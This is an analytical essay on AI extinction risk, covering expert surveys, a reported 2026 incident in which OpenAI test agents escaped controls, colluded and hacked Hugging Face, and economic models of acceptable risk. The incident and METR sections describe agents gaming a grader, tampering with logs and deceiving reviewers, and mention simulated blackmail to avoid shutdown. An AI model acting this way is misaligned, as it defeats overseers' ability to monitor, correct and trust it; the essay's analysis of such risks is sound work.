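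The most quoted estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

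The main question asks how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. A minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that individual answers ranged from 0% to 100% in one survey that used this wording.

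The Forecasting Research Institute asked about deaths instead. In May and June 2026, its standing panel of AI experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and AI remains an assistant, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best people by 2030 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). These experts therefore expect the gain and the danger to rise together, as Jones argued.

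Some people who work at AI companies give higher or more urgent estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two of the highest estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

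| Who | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher in the AI Impacts survey | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | 10% |
| Median expert on the forecasting panel, slow AI progress | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| The same, rapid AI progress | The same | 2100 | 10% |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Ten years | More than 10% |
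| Irving | Extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Williams, as reported | Extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% |

The 10% figure appears three times in the table and means something different each time. A 10% chance within ten years is a risk of about 1% a year, while a 10% chance by 2100 is about 0.14% a year. People also leave out half of the AI Impacts question when they repeat the answer. MIRI's Aaron Scher told TVW that the median researcher saw something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", but the question also covers a future in which people survive but are disempowered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about the 2023 survey that made the same mistake, reporting a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

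### Why the estimates are weak, and why people use them

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not answer, and those who did may be more or less worried than the rest. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underrepresents staff at the leading companies, who now publish less. The survey's leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led critics to underrate the method. But even a perfect sample would not remove the effect of wording. Researchers gave a median date of 2042 when asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked when machines could take over every occupation. If wording can move a date by 56 years, a small change to the question about extinction might also move the 10% a good deal.

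Other surveys suggest that loss of control isn't most experts' main worry. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks that worried them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%. A researcher can believe that AI has a 10% chance of ending human power and, without contradiction, spend more time worrying about fraud or disinformation. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

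Nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate the chance of losing control. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Geoffrey Hinton, who considers 10% within a decade a reasonable estimate, also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

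Experts struggle to make accurate forecasts about AI even a few months ahead. In spring 2026 the same forecasting panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours in April. A new Anthropic model nearly exceeded that forecast before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The experts had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, so their error does not support the sceptics' case.

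Agreement among estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems. When researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the models too gave 10%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* cautions that the answers probably echo the models' training data, including published polls of experts. Human experts read those polls as well, and several people who settle on 10% after seeing each other's figures provide less evidence than several who reach it separately.

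People use these risk estimates anyway because any decision about AI implies one. A government that allows development at full speed is treating the risk as low enough to accept, whether or not it names a figure. Critics who reject an estimate of 10% for lack of data have no better data for 0.1%. The surveys do establish that serious concern about AI extends well beyond a few campaigners, but they are a poor basis for choosing between 5% and 20%.

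### The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible.

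OpenAI let three outside investigators examine what the agents had done and why. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days in total at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

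The agents seem to have been trying to cheat on the test. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the results. They also tried to tamper with logs. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Early accounts had assumed they were looking for the answers. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

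OpenAI asked the outside investigators to study only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own report dates the behaviour to May, more than two months before the attack, and calls the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The investigators therefore established a good deal about what the agents were trying to do in July, but did not study the period when the agents learned to behave that way. OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

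Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Anthropic and other developers of frontier models have had cyber incidents too. These incidents show that small failures of control happen, but they are weak evidence of how often such a failure would become a catastrophe. Suppose that 1,000 AI systems escaped and every escape ended harmlessly. If each escape had a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none (0.997^1000 = 0.05), so the record could not confidently rule that rate out. At the same rate, another 1,000 escapes would have a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Later systems will also be more capable, so past escapes would be an even poorer guide to their risk.

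### Cheating and deception in tests

Researchers can test models for misbehaviour instead of waiting for an accident. METR reviewed leading models in February and March 2026, and some of its results appear in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary of METR's report. At least 16% of the successful runs on tasks that would take a person at least eight hours involved cheating. About 25 of the 44 misalignment incidents that METR analysed involved deception.

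Because the 44 cases were all examples of misbehaviour, they don't show that AI deceives people more than half the time. Working out how common deception is would require knowing how many runs were honest. Only five cases involved deception that could have fooled a user who looked more closely, which is mildly reassuring. The summary attributes the cheating to training that rewards results rather than honest effort. This is the goal misspecification that Bengio and colleagues describe, and developers can at least try to correct it by changing what they reward.

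One of the more worrying cases comes from an Anthropic system card, a document that describes a new model and its tests. An agent cheated on a problem and then widened a confidence interval so that the answer would "look plausible", while reasoning about the people who would review it. It was adjusting its work to mislead its overseers, which required no plan beyond getting the answer accepted.

A good result on a safety test is much harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose that 10% of models are deceptive and that honest models pass the test 98% of the time. If deceptive models don't recognise the test and pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is deceptive from 10% to about 2%. If they do recognise it and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. Reassuring results are therefore most informative when the tests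 resemble ordinary work so closely that a model can't tell the difference.

Monitoring is also reassuring because it can catch misbehavior by a model that has already passed its tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards the company uses for models on sale would have flagged the July attack as unsafe. This is a company's judgment about its own product, and the safeguards help only when they are switched on. OpenAI also plans to monitor more of the reasoning that models write down while they work. Investigators reconstructed much of what the agents in the attack were trying to do, which would have been far harder if the agents had hidden their reasoning.

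### Warning shot or badly run test

To people who fear a loss of control, the events of 2026 look like their predictions coming true early. Agents pursued a goal nobody intended, gained access they were not meant to have, worked together and tried to interfere with the record of their actions. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon.

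Sceptics can accept all the same facts and conclude that the remedy is better security around tests, which engineers know how to provide. OpenAI had told the models to attack computer systems, reduced their safeguards and overlooked the warnings. The models then attacked computer systems to get a better score, but the damage was limited and the companies regained control.

The two sides disagree about how much the attack should change estimates of the risk. Suppose someone thought the chance of a permanent loss of control was 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If such an attack is twice as likely in a world heading for that loss as in one that is not, the odds become 2 to 9 and the chance rises to about 18%. If careless testing makes such an attack equally likely in both, the chance stays at 10%. Campaigners think the attack is much more likely in the first kind of world, while sceptics think it is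 about as likely in either.

Careless testing is itself part of the risk, which weakens the sceptical reading. Competition and haste will not disappear when models become more capable, and a company that ignored warnings in May could ignore them again. The alarmed reading is weakened because the agents cheated for the sake of a particular test, and people do not know whether they would have pursued any aim once it was over. The attack may also have lowered the risk by frightening companies into acting, since OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards.

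Whether the July attack was a loss of control depends on the definition. Stix and colleagues quote both a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities. The bill's definition covers any system operating beyond its intended scope, which would clearly include the attack. The Singapore Consensus definition excludes the attack because it requires that people have no clear path to regaining control.

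### Exceeding instructions, resisting correction and winning

Much of the argument would be clearer if people separated three claims: that AI systems sometimes exceed their instructions, that they may resist correction, and that their resistance might succeed.

The incidents and tests have established the first claim, but it is still uncertain whether the problem is growing. There would be more reason to worry if cheating became more common as models improved, or appeared in everyday work with normal safeguards in place, and less if developers could find its cause and remove it. METR wants investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The sceptics would have good evidence if a company traced the July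 attack to its training, changed that training and saw no return of the behaviour in tests that models could not recognise as tests.

Evidence for the second claim is weaker. Tampering with logs makes correction harder, but the agents seem to have done it to protect a score. TVW notes that models in controlled simulations have tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid a shutdown. Simulations can show that a model is capable of this, but not how often it would happen in real use. It would be much stronger evidence if a model outside a simulation copied itself to avoid replacement, or hid an aim from its developers through several rounds of retraining. It would be evidence against the claim if models accepted shutdown even when it stopped them from finishing a task and they had no reason to suspect a test.

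No incident or test so far comes close to establishing the third claim. The forecasting panel considers a catastrophe much less likely than a smaller disaster. Its median expert sees a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same date, the panel's estimate is 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Some members expect smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before a larger one.

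Both sides argue about the likelihood of losing control mainly from what they find easy to imagine. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent system could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus, because people already ask AI which experiments to run. Eric Xing, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who also trained as a microbiologist, answers that biological work depends on many steps going right in the right order, and that drug design would be easy if a good plan were enough. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports both views. Xing's objection is strong against present systems but weaker against a system that could run many experiments and learn from its failures, which is also what supporters hope AI will do for medicine.

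Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains in the same article that scientific claims must be testable and that predictions of extinction aren't. Nobody can safely test whether AI could defeat humanity, but researchers can observe some of the abilities it would need. According to Business Standard, Amodei warned in September 2026 that without sufficient safeguards, AI could become capable within six to twelve months of directing swarms of agents powerful enough to take over large parts of the internet. If the best models still lose access to networks whenever a competent security team responds by September 2027, the warning was premature. If agents instead kept a hold on well-defended networks for weeks while people tried to remove them, that would be the first direct evidence for the third claim.

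## How much risk a given amount of growth can justify

Even if everyone accepted the AI Impacts survey's median estimate of a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, they would still have to decide whether that is too much. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones calculates how much danger a given gain can justify. He models how long society should run a dangerous but productive AI and, separately, whether it should take a single gamble on AI. Both models value a life by how much a person consumes and how long they live, and treat the catastrophe as the death of everyone.

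### How long to run a dangerous AI

Suppose that AI makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate g while it runs, and that each year of running it carries a probability d of killing everyone. Jones asks how many years society should run it. For simplicity, he assumes that consumption stays constant once society switches the AI off.

Comparing growth with deaths requires expressing the value of life in terms of consumption. Standard estimates value the life of a 40-year-old American, who might live another 40 years, at about $10 million, or $250,000 per remaining year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. This ratio is well above one because people value being alive much more than the last few things they buy.

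At 10% growth, another year of AI raises consumption by 10%. The loss from extinction is valued at 6 times consumption, so a 1% yearly risk of extinction means an expected loss of 6% of consumption, and running the AI is worthwhile. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and society should switch the AI off at once. The gain equals the expected loss at a risk of about 1.7% a year.

Running the AI becomes less attractive as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. Society should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, it should stop when that value has risen from 6 to 10.

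How soon that happens depends on how fast the returns to consumption diminish, which economists measure with a number called gamma. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if gamma is 1, a quarter as much if gamma is 2, and an eighth if gamma is 3. Every doubling of consumption therefore adds the same amount to well-being if gamma is 1, but if gamma is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

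In Jones's model with gamma set to 2, the well-being from a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. A year at today's level is worth 6, a year at twice that level 6.5, and a year at ten times that level 6.9. However much consumption grows, the value stays below 7, so growth can improve a year of life by at most a sixth over today's level.

A year of life is then worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. With gamma at 1, it is worth 6 + log c years (using the natural logarithm), which reaches 10 only when consumption has risen 55-fold. The table shows the results for an AI that brings 10% growth.

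| Gamma | Years to run AI if the risk is 1% a year | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction | If the risk is 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | Stop at once |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | Stop at once |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | Stop at once |

With gamma at 1 and a 1% yearly risk of extinction from AI, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction overall to become 55 times as rich. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. If the yearly risk is 2%, the same society should not run the AI at all.

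Jones admits that the yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". The choice of figures matters a great deal if gamma is 1, but less if it is 2. With gamma at 2, a lower yearly risk makes it worthwhile to run the AI for longer, so the total risk changes little. At 0.14% a year, equivalent to a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, society would run the AI for 23 years and accept a total risk of about 3%. The total never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the yearly risk, whereas with gamma at 1 it can approach 63%.

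A more questionable assumption is that the economy does not grow without AI. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, a post that extends Jones's paper, Tom Houlden (2024) instead assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year whenever the AI is off. AI then adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, and extinction would destroy a future that would have improved even without AI. In one case, with gamma just above 1, the time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15. With gamma at 2, it falls from the 4.5 years in the table to zero, unless society discounts future well-being by more than 7% a year. Houlden considers discount rates of 2% to 4% normal for governments.

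### A single gamble on growth or longer life

Jones's richer model includes ordinary growth. Society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adopting it brings a single, immediate risk of extinction instead of a yearly one. The risk cutoff is 1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future with AI, if all goes well).

With gamma at 2, the value of the future is 7/r − 1/(r + g), where g is the growth rate and r is the rate at which later years count for less. Jones sets r at 2% a year without AI. Half of this is discounting, after allowing for births, and the other half is a mortality rate of 1%, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. The cutoffs then follow in a few steps:

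1. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, and the future is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325.
2. With 10% growth from AI, it is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.
3. With unlimited consumption, it is worth 7/0.02 = 350, so the cutoff rises only to 7.1%.
4. If AI brings 10% growth and also halves mortality, r falls to 1.5% and the future is worth 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458. The cutoff is 29%.

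Longer life counts for much more than wealth in this model because its value doesn't level off. Extra consumption adds less and less to a person's welfare as they get richer, but their hundred-and-fiftieth year is worth as much as any other year at the same consumption, apart from discounting. Halving mortality raises the value of the future by a third (0.02/0.015 = 1.33), while even unlimited consumption can't raise the value of any year by more than a sixth. Jones describes extinction and mortality as being "in the same units", since to an individual both are chances of dying.

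The table gives his cutoffs for other values of gamma.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Unlimited consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

A 10% risk is above every cutoff for wealth alone when gamma is 2 or 3, but below every cutoff that includes halved mortality. Two people who accept both the median survey answer and Jones's model could therefore disagree about whether to build AI if only one of them expects it to cure the diseases of old age. The AI Futures Project's example of a 40% risk under pacing would be too high for both.

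The high cutoffs for medicine depend on comparing the risky AI with a world where mortality never improves. Suppose that ordinary research, or AI tools too limited to escape human control, could cut mortality from 1% to 0.75% without risking extinction. The future without the risky AI would then be worth 373 instead of 325, and the cutoff for halving mortality would fall from 29% to 18%. The strongest argument for a risky AI is therefore that it would find cures that safer methods could not, or find them much sooner.

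### When the distant future counts for more

Jones finds that people who care more about later generations would accept less extinction risk only if AI brings wealth without longer life. With gamma at 2, lowering the discount rate, net of births, from 1% a year to −0.45% reduces the cutoff for unlimited consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. The cutoff falls because more of the future is at stake, and much of it is so far ahead that ordinary growth would have made people rich by then anyway. The cutoff approaches zero as r does.

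If AI also halves mortality, the same change in discounting raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. Without AI, r is now 0.55% a year, so the future counts as about 182 years of undiscounted life. With AI, r is 0.05% and the future counts as 2,000 years, about eleven times as much, which is enough to justify a very high risk.

This result is fragile, because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. It also depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate is constant, which means that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever and that much of the gain consists of additional people. He replies with a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year. If society doesn't discount the future, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the total amount of life, which would justify a 50% risk of extinction. That cutoff is still very high, and the example still treats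 a larger population as a benefit that can make up for the risk of extinction.

In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) shows that the highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how the model values additional people. Suppose AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. If every additional person counts equally, the cutoff is a 52% risk. If additional people count for less as the population grows, it falls to 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly their value diminishes.

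harsimony also asks what would happen to a society that faced such a choice more than once. If it took five gambles at 29% each, its chance of surviving them all would be 18%. A society that followed Jones's model would stop well before that, because each success would leave less mortality to remove. With gamma at 2 and his usual discount rate, even unlimited consumption and an end to all ordinary deaths would justify a total risk of at most 54%. That is below the 75% chance of an AI takeover in the AI Futures Project's example of development at full speed.

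### Is gamma really 2?

Most of the cautious results require a gamma of 2 or more. Jones prefers values above 1, as do many economists. With a gamma of 1 or less, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption, an implication he finds unappealing. harsimony puts the measured value at around 1.5.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, offers evidence for a much lower gamma in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* Studies of how much people will pay for safety find that when income rises by 1%, the value they place on their lives rises by only 0.5% to 1%. In Jones's framework, that implies a gamma of about 0.3 to 0.8. A gamma of 2 would imply that this value rises by more than 2%.

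A comparison in Judith Chevalier's *Existential AI risk* (2025) also suggests that gamma is below 2. European GDP per person is about half of American GDP per person, and estimates of the value of a life are also about half as large in Europe. If gamma were 2, the European estimates should be only about a fifth as large.

If Lashkari's numbers are right, Jones's first model implies that with 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, society should run the AI forever, even though extinction would eventually become certain. This is because the value of a year of life would never reach ten years of consumption. Few people would accept that conclusion, which is a reason to distrust the model far outside the range of incomes for which anyone has data. The ceiling on well-being is a claim about how much better life would be at levels such as 55 times present consumption, and the studies cannot test it because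 they compare people alive today.

### Safety research and other omissions

Jones treats the danger as fixed, although he notes that safety research could lower it, in which case waiting for this research might be best. Houlden calculates the effect of a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, for an AI that brings 30% growth. In the most favourable case the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, but in most of his cases it reduces that value slightly. The pause helps only if the returns to consumption diminish slowly and either society discounts the future little or the pause cuts the yearly risk to 0.9%.

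A pause does least for people who gain least from extra wealth because they would run the AI for only a few years, so a slightly lower yearly risk removes little of their total danger. The result also depends on Houlden's assumption that six months of research can lower the risk only modestly. In Gan's model, by contrast, a year of safety research can cut the risk from 75% to 8% or less. Houlden also let the planner choose how long to pause, but in August 2025 he reported an error in that calculation, and the corrected version recommends a pause in some cases where the original did not.

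*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. This affects which probability to use in the model. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of misalignment, and a 25% chance that a misaligned system would kill everyone, should compare the cutoff with the 5% chance of extinction rather than the 20% chance of misalignment.

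Lashkari asks about catastrophes in which nobody dies, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that consumption, utility and survival leave out much of what makes a life good. This matters for loss of control because people could survive it but have no power over their future. If such a future were worth half as much as one without AI, rather than nothing, the cutoff would rise from 4.9% to 9.3% with gamma at 2 and 10% growth. But loss of control is also more likely than extinction, since it can happen in more ways, so the case for going ahead may be no stronger.

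Jones also counts extinction as many separate deaths. In his model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that their view would lower the cutoffs. Lashkari adds that people may reasonably treat an unknown probability differently from a measurable one. Someone following a very cautious rule would judge each option by the worst plausible risk. If that risk were 2% a year, they would stop, even if most experts thought 1% more likely.

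### How much to spend on safety

If companies are going to build AI anyway, it may be more useful to calculate how much to spend on making it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

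His main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction over the next ten years. He also assumes that research can eliminate at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of what research can eliminate. In the model, the best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, leaving future generations out of all of them. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) quotes him as saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

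The larger shares are hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million per life. At a GDP of $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, but the fall in risk from 1% to 0.67% would be worth only about $33,000 to them. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model weighs ten years of reduced consumption as if they were one. Lashkari's slides show a similar gap between a rough version of the calculation, which gives about $1,000 per person, and Jones's main case, which gives nearly $14,000.

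Spending 1% of GDP on AI safety research for ten years would cost each American $8,500, so it is worthwhile if it lowers their chance of dying by at least 0.085 percentage points. On Jones's assumptions about how well the research works, it would lower a 1% risk by 0.03 points and a 10% risk by 0.33 points. The spending is therefore worthwhile if the risk is above about 2.5%, or at a lower risk if the research works better than he assumes. Many of the experts surveyed put the risk well above 2.5%.

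None of this requires giving weight to people not yet born. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue more generally that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They think this is a better basis for democratic policy than appeals to the far future, which could require extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

Governments do not seem to value lives this highly when the danger is extinction. Chevalier examines American spending on deflecting asteroids, which she estimates at no more than $3 billion. If that spending cut the ten-year chance of a strike wiping out the American population by 0.0012 percentage points, it would save about 4,000 lives on average, at $0.75 million per life. This is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method suggests for a ten-year horizon. She suggests that people may regard extinction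 as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may find such small probabilities hard to understand. The second explanation is more plausible for AI, because nobody can tell voters what the probability is.

Money spent on preventing extinction protects everybody, so each country also has a reason to let others pay. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on protection against asteroids, and other countries spend very little.

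### A planner and a race

In both of Jones's models, a single planner weighs everyone's interests and decides whether to use AI. In reality several companies decide, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows how competition can prevent them from acting on the planner's calculation. In its model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Splitting the same resources among more companies increases both total speed and the risk of doom. Once the market passes a critical size, companies race even though winning has a negative expected value for them.

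A company in that position could accept every number in Jones's tables and still carry on. Jones calls the race a prisoner's dilemma and adds that each company may believe it is safer than its rivals. He suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances. The risk cutoff is therefore more useful to a government choosing such policies than to a company deciding how fast to develop AI.

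### Why rich and poor should weigh the gamble differently

A planner would also have to decide whose consumption to use. A year of life is worth six years of consumption for the average American, but with gamma at 2 the figure is 7c − 1, where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of that average, so it is much higher for the rich than for the poor. The table applies Jones's first model to three people whose consumption would each grow by 10% a year.

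| Consumption (American average = 1) | Value of a year of life, in years of own consumption | How long they would run AI at a 1% yearly risk | How long they would run AI at a 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 11.5 years (total risk 11%) | 5.4 years (total risk 10%) |
| 1 | 6 | 4.5 years (total risk 4%) | Not at all |
| 2 | 13 | Not at all | Not at all |

A poorer person accepts more danger because growth would pay for things they badly need, while a richer person already has most of what money can buy and would be risking a comfortable life for little gain. The same reasoning applies to countries. Chevalier warns that if the United States restrained AI to reduce the risk, poorer countries with more to gain from growth might pursue the riskier development themselves.

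This pattern depends on gamma. With gamma at 1, the three people would differ much less, and all of them would run the AI for more than 30 years at a 1% yearly risk. If gamma is as low as Lashkari's evidence suggests, the pattern reverses and the rich should be slightly more willing to gamble.

The acceptable risk also depends on who receives the growth, but the models assume the same growth rate for everyone. With gamma at 2, a person with half the average consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while a person with twice the average should accept less than 0.8%. If the poorer person is a worker whose consumption would grow by only 1% a year, and the richer one owns shares in AI companies and would gain 30% a year, the worker should accept at most 0.4% and the owner at most 2.3%.

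At a yearly risk of 1%, an unequal division of the gains would therefore reverse both positions, so that the worker opposed AI and the owner supported it, even though extinction would kill them both. A dividend of the kind Altman proposes would give the worker a reason to accept the risk. If the whole gain went to capital, workers would be risking their lives for other people's income.

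## Whose lives count, and who may consent to the risk

Workers who gained no income from AI might still want the cures it could bring. In Jones's model, longer life justifies far more danger than extra wealth does. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long known for his warnings about existential risk, builds a case for AI mainly on longer life in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now.

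### Surgery for a fatal illness

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a player risks death for nothing worth having. Bostrom thinks it is more like surgery for severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient is unlikely to die on any given day but may have only months left. Surgery might kill them at once or give them many more years. He argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people already die every day.

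He then works out what risk would be worth taking for people who simply wanted to live as long as possible:

1. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes that the average person has 40 years left.
2. He supposes that superintelligence would find treatments that keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.
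3. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years.
4. This is more than 40 years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

If the new medicine raised remaining life only to 60 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Doubting the medicine lowers the cutoff less than one might expect. Someone who saw only a 10% chance of the 1,400 years, and otherwise expected no gain, would still expect an average of 176 more years after a successful launch, for a cutoff of 77%.

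Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, where he warned in the discussion that it "would risk being highly misleading" to call a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation shows only that launching would lengthen expected life on these assumptions. It leaves out who would gain, and it counts a person's thousandth year as much as their next one. He notes in the paper that few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

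### How long to wait

A patient can also wait for a safer operation. Similarly, people can delay launching superintelligence while safety research lowers the risk, but some of them will die before the launch. To weigh these effects in a simplified example, suppose that 2.5% of people die each year, so they have 40 years left on average. A launch today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, and research lowers that risk at a continuous rate of 20% a year. Assume, too, that people care only about living through a successful launch.

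| Launch after | Risk at launch | Chance of being alive just before launch | Chance of living through a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 years | 22% | 90% | 70% |
| 7.5 years | 11% | 83% | 74% |
| 10 years | 7% | 78% | 73% |
| 20 years | 1% | 61% | 60% |

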